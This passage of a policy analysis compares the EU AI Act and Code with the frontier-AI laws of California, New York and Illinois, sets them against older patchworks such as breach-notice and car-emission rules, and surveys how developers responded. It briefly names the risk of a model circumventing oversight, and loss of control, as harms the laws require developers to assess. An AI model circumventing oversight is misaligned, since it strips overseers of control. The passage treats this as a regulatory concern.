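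The state columns in the table below follow the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the EU column relies on CSIS's description of the EU AI Act and the Code. China's rules come after the table because they are organised so differently.

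| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties; 10²⁵, or designation by the AI Office, for the full set | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | As California | As California |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | As California | As California |
| Risks covered | Those in the state laws, plus societal risks such as large-scale manipulation | Mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | As California | As California |
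| Level of harm | No casualty minimum; one death is a serious incident | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property | As California | As California |
| Outside check | Model evaluation by outsiders, with exceptions | None required; developer discloses any it used | As California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York |
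| Internal use | Duties depend on offering the model in the EU | Framework must cover it; regular risk summaries go to the state | As California | As California |
| Whistleblowers | A separate EU directive protects them | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | Much as California |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York |

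The table suggests that CSIS's division between "how" and "what" is slightly oversimplified. The three states agree almost word for word on what to govern, but differ on how to govern it, in their rules on deadlines, audits, whistleblowers and registration. The split that CSIS describes holds mainly between the United States and the EU. A legislature could therefore remove the procedural differences between states by changing a few lines, whereas removing the international differences would require agreement on which risks governments should regulate.

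The difference in compute thresholds also greatly affected how many models each law would cover in the spring of 2026. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of them would fall in the EU's upper tier, but only the three largest would fall under the state laws. The true number may be higher, since these are outsiders' estimates. The state laws also count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

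A fixed compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities. The EU therefore lets its AI Office designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as subject to the full duties. Michigan's bill instead applies when a developer has spent more than $5 million on computation for the model and more than $100 million on computation for all its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. New York tried a similar spending test for models distilled from larger ones, then dropped it. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

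### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The state laws partly cover this internal use. The frameworks they require must explain how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule and notify the state, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

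These summaries are confidential and cover the developer's own assessments. The public report on a model's capabilities and risks is due only when the developer deploys the model, which under all three acts means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A state office could therefore know about a powerful internal model long before the public did, but it would know only what the developer chose to examine and summarise.

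The EU's rule is tied to market access, so it applies less fully to models that a company does not release. The US state laws cover these models more broadly, although they list a narrower set of harms and impose much smaller fines.

### China's different object

China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public rather than to models above a certain size. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post by the law student Aryan Sharma, describes the Chinese approach as controlling content in advance, with duties to moderate content and label synthetic media. Compute thresholds and casualty figures would add little to rules of this kind.

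Content control has no real counterpart in the other regimes. The EU Code's coverage of large-scale manipulation comes closest, but a developer can assess that risk without keeping any particular subject or opinion out of its model's answers. The state laws don't regulate political content.

New York and Illinois require disclosure statements that resemble China's algorithm filings in form, but the state statements list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and contain nothing about how the model works. China's security assessment also resembles the risk assessments required elsewhere, but the provider has to pass it. In the US states, developers set their own thresholds and judge their own results.

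The legal texts match most closely on labelling. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act both require providers to mark synthetic content, but none of the three state frontier laws does. A developer could plausibly build one marking system for both China and the EU, though it would have to meet each side's technical requirements.

### When someone steals a model

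The practical differences are easiest to see in incident reporting. Every duty in the table would apply to a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue that offers a model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP across the United States and the EU. The model is at three times the states' compute threshold and thirty times the EU's upper one, and the company's revenue is ten times the states' minimum.

Suppose the developer discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights, but nobody has been harmed. The EU Code, as CSIS describes it, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, so the developer must tell the AI Office within five days. It doesn't have to tell any of the three states, because their identical definitions of a "critical safety incident" cover the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

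If the company learns the same morning that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient has died, the theft then meets the state definition.

| Who must be told | Deadline | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable police or public safety authority | Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | All three state laws, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's DIGIT office | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Theft of weights resulting in death |
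| Illinois's emergency agency and its Attorney General | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Theft of weights resulting in death |
| The EU's AI Office | 6 February for the breach, 11 February for the death | Serious cybersecurity breach; death of a person |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 February | Theft of weights resulting in death |

If the death came to light only on 10 February, the state deadlines would run from that day, after the EU deadline for the breach had passed. If the events had happened in December 2026, the developer would have had no duties under the New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force. A breach that exposed customers' personal data could also trigger ordinary data-breach laws, which the AI statutes leave in place.

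The 24-hour duty has an odd gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. Read literally, the state laws would not require a developer to warn anyone that thieves were about to use its model in a first attack. Harm from a catastrophic risk is separately reportable, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If human hackers directed a stolen model and did $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it in any of the three states.

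The whistleblower section of California's own act uses a wider definition that also counts theft of weights if it causes property damage. This extends the act's protection to more employees but does not expand what the company must report. The June 2026 federal discussion draft would drop the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Duties that add up and duties that conflict

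The developer in this example can obey every rule by preparing one report within 72 hours and sending versions of it to several offices. Duties like these are cumulative. They would conflict only if obeying one meant breaking another.

The states deliberately made their duties cumulative. All three acts provide, in nearly the same sentence, that their duties add to those in any other law and relieve nobody of them. A filing in New York therefore doesn't discharge the duty to file in Illinois, even if the two reports are identical. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. By that definition, the state laws are interoperable with a possible federal rule, because they could accept reports made under it, but they have no arrangement for accepting one another's reports.

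The states even differ in how federal rules could stand in for their own. New York, unlike California, would also require copies of the federal incident reports. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the whole act through a federal rule, but only if that rule also required independent audits. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's, but it would be hard to call "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A federal law modelled on California's could therefore leave those two states' separate reporting requirements in place unless it also preempted them.

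Most of the remaining differences also add requirements without creating conflicts. A developer that keeps its records for the ten years the EU requires will usually meet the states' requirements as well. An assessment that covers the EU's list of risks can also cover the shorter American list. Illinois's auditors and the outside evaluators in the EU Code do different jobs, so a developer may need both, but hiring one doesn't prevent it from hiring the other.

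Developers have a reason to publish separate safety frameworks for the EU and the United States, because the three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company publishes a single worldwide framework and includes a stricter commitment to satisfy the EU Code, such as outside evaluation before release, a state attorney general could probably enforce that commitment too, at least where it concerns catastrophic risk. The company might therefore prefer an American framework that promises less. This legal exposure raises the extra cost of a single worldwide practice (E), even if the safety work itself costs no more.

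True conflicts are hard to find. The state acts avoid a clash between publication duties and secrecy laws by letting developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. New York's and Illinois's acts have no such exception, so a developer could have to breach either the act or its contract if a federal customer insisted on more secrecy than the redaction clauses allow. Sharma's post argues that companies cannot work smoothly under the EU, Chinese and American approaches without restructuring their operations, but it names no pair of AI rules that contradict each other. Its best examples are restrictions on moving data between countries, which companies can usually satisfy by storing the data separately.

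The most plausible conflict involves export controls. The US government could bar non-US citizens from accessing a model, as its June 2026 directive did with Mythos and Fable. If the AI Office demanded access to that model for its European staff, the developer could not obey both governments. It might avoid the conflict by persuading the AI Office to appoint American evaluators, or perhaps by withdrawing the model from the EU. Aligning the EU Code with the state laws would not prevent this conflict, because it is between a safety rule and a national security order.

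### Why the texts look alike

CSIS doubts that the similarity comes from a Brussels effect. It points out that the first influential text on frontier models was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which supplied the compute threshold in most state bills and gave EU negotiators a benchmark. After that, in CSIS's account, the frameworks developed in parallel because the same people and companies worked on many of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on risk mitigation for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few developers lobbied everywhere, and several civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

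The three state acts omit the EU law's lower compute threshold, its designation of smaller models and the societal risks it covers. Some of these distinctive features should have appeared if the states had been importing EU law, so their absence supports CSIS, at least against the idea that American legislators copied the EU's text.

Copying, however, explains more of the similarity between the state laws than shared experts do. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators replaced much of New York's text with California's. The governor had signed the original in December 2025 and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's act also closely follows the definitions and structure of the earlier laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. All three acts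 have the same gap in the 24-hour duty, which three groups of drafters would be unlikely to arrive at separately. CSIS itself describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's milder bill once it was enacted.

The experts' influence also had limits. SB 53 adopted key elements of the governor's expert report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That report recommended both whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. California kept the whistleblower protection but made the evaluation optional. New York's first version contained both provisions, but its final version requires neither. The California Legislature lists three outside sponsors of SB 53 (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project), which fits CSIS's account of advocacy groups carrying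 ideas into bills. But where experts and advocates wanted more than the companies would accept, the companies mostly prevailed, with Illinois's audit the main exception.

The legislatures of California and New York both state in their acts that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. In a 2025 report summarised by CSIS, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several of these published frameworks with the safety and security measures in the EU Code and found a great deal of alignment. CSIS takes this as a sign of global coherence. But the comparison cannot show who followed whom. Developers may have adjusted their frameworks to the Code, or the Code's drafters, who consulted the developers, may have written down what the companies already did. The comparison also covers only documents, so a company whose framework closely matches the Code could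 still test its models poorly.

EU law may still have helped less visibly. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply eight weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so developers selling in Europe already had to assess and reduce serious risks. That left them with less to lose from a mild American law that required similar work. CSIS's evidence about shared experts doesn't rule this out.

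Why the state laws agree matters for stability. If their legislatures copied California, they could also copy a later California amendment, whether it made the law stricter or weaker. If the laws instead record what developers already do, they could stop matching practice as developers change it.

### From wording to enforcement

New York's DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, but California's act gives its Office of Emergency Services no such power. New York's rules could therefore become considerably stricter than California's even if the two statutes remain almost the same.

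The three states' laws will also differ in how compliance is verified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against the use of SB 53 as a national model, but the text of the act supports this claim. New York's act has the same weakness and lacks California's whistleblower protections. From 2028, Illinois will have auditors with access to unredacted documents, and their published findings could give the attorneys general of California and New York evidence that their own states' laws don't produce.

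The shared measures may also be only the least that everyone would accept. CSIS calls them a minimum common denominator and cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. The duties dropped during drafting were mostly those that would have constrained a developer's decisions: the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing models that were too dangerous, and compulsory outside evaluation. The remaining duties are largely to make plans, publish them and keep to them.

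Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 shows what such a duty can and cannot do. CSIS writes that no authority could have compelled the company to hold the model back, which is slightly too strong because SB 53 was already in force. If Anthropic's own framework had ruled out a general release, California could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million for going ahead with one. But SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

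## Older patchworks in other industries

Frontier AI rules differ between US states and between countries, but they are too new to show whether such a patchwork can last. Other industries have operated under similar patchworks for decades. Data-breach laws and car emission standards vary by US state, while bank capital rules and aircraft certification vary by country.

### Data-breach notices

In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when an outsider had obtained their personal data. The law took effect in 2003, according to a chart by Dempsey, Saniuk-Heinig and colleagues for the privacy association IAPP. Most other states acted only after a scandal in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold the details of about 145,000 people to impostors posing as business owners. California's law required the company to notify Californians,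 and after the publicity it notified people in other states too, as Regan recounts in *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (2009). Twenty-two states passed notification laws in 2005, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). By June 2009, 44 states had them, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to pass one.

Members of Congress introduced almost twenty breach-notification bills in 2005 and 2006, and several cleared committees, but Congress has never passed a general statute. Regan attributes the early failures to disputes over preemption, the purpose and effectiveness of notices, and which breaches to cover, made worse by overlapping committee jurisdictions. Congress did agree on narrower rules for veterans' data and health records. Software companies and banks were asking for a single federal law by 2006, so strong industry demand for preemption has gone unmet for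 two decades.

Companies found ways to cope with differing state laws on data breaches. One California retailer used its home state's law as a baseline and planned a grid of other states' requirements to check after a breach, according to Computerwoche's *Three more US states add laws on data breaches*. Taylor (2018), a lawyer who advises companies on breaches, gave the fullest description in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining the Current Data Security and Breach Notification Regulatory Regime*. There were then 52 laws, counting the District of Columbia and three territories. Some required a notice to describe what had happened, while Massachusetts prohibited the notice from describing the nature of the breach. Such direct conflicts are hard to find in AI law. A company could resolve this one by writing one letter for Massachusetts and another for everyone else that combined the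 other states' requirements.

Taylor was arguing for preemption and had no reason to make the task sound easy, so his account is good evidence that a national company can manage it. Such a company can still make mistakes. Relias Media's *Myriad State Requirements Complicate Breach Response* quotes a lawyer who warns that a broad letter can miss a requirement that only one state has, and that states set different thresholds for notifying their attorneys general.

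Taylor also found that the strictest state rules on protecting data, such as those of Massachusetts, often became the national standard in practice, because large companies adopted one security programme for the whole country. A company with customers in only a few states could do less, and 35 states imposed no general duty to protect data. Frontier developers resemble the large companies because they operate nationally.

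The breach laws never became uniform. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 20 of 51 jurisdictions that set a numeric deadline for telling consumers, from 30 to 60 days, and 36 that also require a report to a state agency. According to the same source, California did not replace its vague deadline with a 30-day one until 2025. States had little reason to compete by weakening their laws, since the duty to notify depends on where the customer lives.

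It is less clear whether the laws achieved much. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used Federal Trade Commission data to compare identity theft before and after states adopted them. The laws reduced it by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the summary in the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied individual provisions using synthetic controls, which compare each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of states that have not. Basic disclosure duties and the right to sue had small effects, but a duty to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled.

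Kesari could make this comparison only because the states' laws differed. The three state AI laws are so alike that they offer fewer such comparisons. The most promising one involves Illinois's audit duty. Catastrophes are also far rarer than identity theft, so researchers would have to measure something else, such as how often auditors find broken commitments.

### Two standards for cars

The first federal statute on car emissions, in 1965, left states free to set their own standards. Several prepared to do so, and manufacturers faced the prospect of what a federal appeals court later called "an anarchic patchwork". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which had begun controlling vehicle pollution a decade earlier. California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban, and the agency can refuse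 only on three limited grounds. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a ruling of September 2026.

A manufacturer therefore faces at most two standards, however many states want stricter rules. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following its standards account for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

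The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) explains why manufacturers often preferred to build one version of a car for every state. A second version requires extra design, certification and stock, and each version has to be sent to the right states. General Motors employed full-time staff to make sure its sales met California's average emission limit in each state where it applied. Honda tried to certify at least some models to both the California and federal standards. Manufacturers would not give the Council's committee their cost figures, so nobody outside the companies could say how much money building one version saved.

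The clearest sign of their size is a bargain that carmakers proposed in 1993. Massachusetts, New York and Maine had adopted California's programme, and other north-eastern states had pledged to follow. The National Research Council describes how manufacturers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in every state except California if the north-eastern states gave up California's rules. After four years of negotiation, the cleaner cars were to reach the north-east from 1999 and the rest of the country from 2001. Four states refused to join. The EPA still calculated that the deal would cut pollution in the north-east more than if every state there adopted California's programme, partly because people bring in cars from elsewhere.

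The manufacturers were also trying to stop the spread of a different Californian rule. In 1990 the state had ordered large manufacturers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998 and 10% by 2003. Only battery cars could then qualify. The regulator at first expected batteries to add $1,350 to the price of a car, but by 2000 its staff put the extra cost at about $20,000. By then the regulator had cancelled the requirement for 1998 to 2002, and General Motors had spent an estimated $1 billion developing electric cars that few people bought. Manufacturers would accept cleaner petrol engines nationwide but not electric cars. The extra cost of applying the strict rule everywhere (E) was small for cleaner petrol engines and very large for electric cars.

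The National Research Council sees a benefit even in the failure, because the losses were confined to a small part of the national market. California's successful limits on petrol cars were the main reason federal standards for 2004 were as strict as they were. Because one state in the patchwork had stricter rules, the rest of the country could see which requirements were feasible before adopting them.

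### The attack on the waiver

For about fifty years the arrangement looked secure. The EPA fully denied California a waiver only once. In February 2025 it relabelled as "rules" three waivers granted in the previous two years. That let Congress cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, which limits Senate debate to ten hours, preventing a filibuster. President Trump signed the cancellations on 12 June 2025. They blocked California's phase-out of new petrol cars by 2035 and two sets of lorry standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025). California and ten other states sued. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* records that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers were not rules.

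The EPA relabelled six more waivers in June and July 2026, including one from 2009. On 2 September a federal judge ordered the agency to withdraw or correct these changes, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). The administration has asked an appeals court to restore them, as Goldberg reported in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (2026). In a separate case, the administration argues that California has no authority over greenhouse gases from cars.

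California's surviving standards have meanwhile become more important because federal regulation has weakened. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that the federal government now has almost no effective policy on carbon emissions from cars, so California's rules set the minimum that manufacturers must meet to avoid penalties. Many companies have been willing to build all their cars to those rules. A weak federal standard can therefore have little effect on what companies do if stricter state rules remain in force.

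The state AI laws are better protected against this attack. California, New York and Illinois needed no federal permission to pass them, so there is no waiver to relabel, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill to override them. But the car case also shows that even an arrangement that has lasted fifty years is not safe once a government that controls part of its legal basis wants to end it.

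### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital because they can then lend more for each dollar shareholders invest. A country that lets its banks hold little capital gives them an advantage over foreign rivals, and when one of them fails, the losses spread to its creditors abroad. Countries therefore have an incentive to undercut one another's capital requirements in a race to the bottom.

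Cooperation between countries on bank supervision began with the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne. German authorities closed it in June 1974, after its trading partners had paid it in Deutschmarks but before they had received the dollars it owed them. By the end of that year, the central bank governors of the leading industrial countries had founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee first worked out who should supervise banks that operated across borders, and took longer to agree on how much capital those banks needed.

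The debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 showed how little capital large American banks held against their foreign loans. In 1983 Congress told regulators to require more capital and to seek similar rules abroad, because American banks complained that Japanese competitors operated with less. In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom announced a common standard and raised the prospect of applying it to foreign banks in their markets. New York and London were too important for those banks to leave. In 1988 the full Basel Committee agreed that internationally active banks would have to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

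Under those rules, a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to an ordinary company, $4 million for $100 million of home mortgages, which counted at half their value, and none for lending to the government of a rich country. Banks could therefore reduce the capital they needed by choosing assets that the rules treated as safer than they were, so agreement on a common capital ratio did not end arbitrage.

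Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, dispute the view that governments were simply solving a shared problem. They argue that American politicians had imposed costs on their own banks and wanted to shift some of those costs to foreign competitors. The two accounts are compatible, because a country with a large market can raise standards abroad for selfish reasons and the new standards may still be safer than the old ones.

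The Basel Committee's rules on bank capital have no legal force until each country adopts them. A revision in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that many had far too little capital. In 2010 the committee raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. It also began checking whether members' laws matched its rules, and in 2014 reviewers found the EU's version materially non-compliant, but the committee had no power to punish the EU. Governments still consider what competing countries are doing when they adopt the rules. In January 2025 the UK postponed its version of the latest rules by a year, partly to see what the United States would do.

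### Aircraft certification

An airliner may cross several countries in a day, so a separate design for each would be impractical. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet minimum standards, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, now sets. The main authorities have more detailed agreements for new designs. Under the US-EU agreement, in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's territory carries out the full certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing and the EU's agency, EASA, for Airbus. The other authority then validates the result, concentrating on matters such as novel features and differences between the two sets of rules, and can still refuse a certificate.

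Accepting another authority's certification saves years of repeated work, but it passes on that authority's mistakes. The FAA had delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA certified the design in March 2017, and other authorities accepted it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

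Other countries had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft. But China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, a day before the United States. A review panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. EASA then did its own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the aircraft until January 2023.

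Mutual recognition survived all this, although foreign authorities began to check more for themselves and a new US law tightened control of delegated work. It counts as stable in the sense used here because it re-formed after a severe shock. It could re-form partly because no authority had given up its power to ground an aircraft.

### Did competition lower standards?

Histories like these cannot show how often governments weaken rules to compete, but some statistical studies have tried to measure it. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined how US states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws between 1985 and 2000. It found that each state's enforcement effort depended on that of the states with which it competed for investment. In a race to the bottom, states should respond mainly when their rivals are laxer, but Konisky found little sign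 of this, and states seemed to follow their rivals toward stricter enforcement as well as laxer enforcement.

Banking provides stronger evidence that business moves. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that banks sent more money to countries with fewer restrictions, particularly where property and creditor rights were strong. *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. It found that tighter restrictions on a bank's activities at home were associated with looser lending standards abroad, and that the association was stronger where supervision at home was weak.

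Both banking studies measure what banks did under existing rules, and neither shows governments lowering their rules in response. Money can also cross a border much faster than a data centre or a research team. For frontier AI, the closer parallel may be a developer that keeps its headquarters where it is and does its riskiest work where oversight is weakest.

### The conditions applied to frontier AI

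Five conditions help explain why the cases turned out differently. The entries in this table are judgements, and someone else might change several of them.

| | Breach notices | Car emissions | Bank capital | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies split the product by territory? | Easily | At a cost | Partly, through local subsidiaries | Hardly | Features yes, core safety work no |
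| Does harm cross borders? | Little | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly, for the worst harms |
| Can regulators check one another's work? | Little need to | Yes, with repeatable tests | Partly | Yes, with effort | Not yet reliably |
| How fast does the product change? | Slowly | Over years | Faster than the rules | Over decades | Within months |
| Is there a higher authority? | Congress, which has not acted | Congress, which capped the number of standards | None | None that can certify | Congress over the states, none over countries |
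| Result | Lasting difference | Two standards, now under attack | Common minimum, unevenly applied | Mutual recognition with independent checks | Still open |

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions kept these patchworks stable. The cases are also well known partly because they lasted, so patchworks that collapsed early are missing, except for the one that threatened carmakers between 1965 and 1967. In all four industries, governments were responding to harm that had already happened, such as smog, fraud, bank failures and crashes. Frontier AI laws mainly address catastrophes that have not occurred, so regulators have much less experience to draw on when correcting a bad rule.

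The cases still help distinguish between parts of the AI patchwork. Incident reports and published frameworks resemble breach notices, because a developer can cheaply prepare a different document for each authority. Differences in these requirements could last for decades without causing much trouble. Model evaluations and the protection of weights are more like a car's engine. An affordable rule on them should spread as California's petrol standards did, while one as expensive as the state's electric-car mandate was in the 1990s would probably meet the same resistance.

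The worst harms from AI would cross borders as a bank failure does, and both international cases suggest that governments then find it hard to keep their rules separate. They agreed on minimum standards for banks and on recognizing one another's certificates for aircraft. Each arrangement depends on information that officials can inspect. For example, an aviation authority can study another's test data under agreed technical standards. AI regulators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough, and developers keep much of the relevant information secret. Mutual recognition of AI tests would require solving both problems, and the 737 MAX is a reason for each authority to keep the right to run its own tests.

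Frontier AI differs most from all four in how fast it changes. Fourteen years passed between Herstatt's failure and the first Basel capital accord, and banks then had more than four years to comply. States that copy California's car standards must give manufacturers two years' notice. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time, so a common standard negotiated as slowly as the Basel accord could be obsolete by the time it took effect. Separate authorities can each revise their rules sooner, but a developer would then have to keep up with all of them.

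Congress could still simplify the American part of the patchwork by following the car settlement, a middle course between a federal ceiling and a simple floor. It would set one federal standard, allow one stricter state standard, and let every other state choose between them. There would then be only two standards, however many states wanted to regulate. But if California's stricter standard depended on a federal waiver, as its car rules do, it would be vulnerable to the kind of attack that began in 2025.

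## What frontier developers have done

Frontier developers have had eleven months to respond to California's SB 53 and four months to respond to the European Commission's enforcement powers, whereas carmakers have had half a century to choose between building one version of a car and building two. Much of the developers' response so far has consisted of signing or refusing to sign the EU Code of Practice and publishing safety frameworks to satisfy the new laws.

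### Signing the Code

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list.

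A company that declines to sign the Code must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't adhere to the Code has to show compliance by other means. It also gives up the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). By declining to sign, Meta therefore chose a different way to prove compliance and remained subject to the Act.

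Bertuzzi also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Act makes refusal inconvenient, but Meta's absence from the list of signatories more than a year later shows that a large American company could refuse.

xAI's partial signature fits the theory of when companies separate their markets. A company that dislikes a rule has most reason to resist it when it can't confine the rule to Europe, and a copyright policy is hard to confine because it affects what goes into training. xAI must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties, though, and the other large American signatories accepted all three chapters.

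### Legal frameworks and voluntary ones

Frontier developers had safety frameworks before state laws required them. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind dated between April and September 2025, before SB 53 was signed. Several developers revised their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic published a new one the same month. Google followed in April 2026, OpenAI in May and xAI again in June, all before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

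OpenAI and Anthropic have separated what the law requires from what they do voluntarily, rather than writing one document for Europe and a less demanding one for the United States. A developer could have reason to promise less in the United States, because a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic did the same in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

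Google kept a single framework. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes that choice in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considers the separation at the other two companies unnecessary. But a promise in the voluntary document is harder for a state attorney general to enforce, so a company can put its more ambitious commitments there, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

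| | EU Code | Latest framework for legal duties | Separate voluntary policy | Treatment of harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Frontier Compliance Framework, first published December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | In the compliance framework, outside the voluntary policy's thresholds |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Listed, but with no risk tiers yet |
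| Google | All chapters | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | None | Has its own critical capability level |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | None mentioned in the framework | Listed, without a section of its own |

Meta fits this comparison imperfectly because it has refused to sign the Code, though it has evidently still produced the main document the Code calls for. It had version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in July 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts it among the five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines neared.

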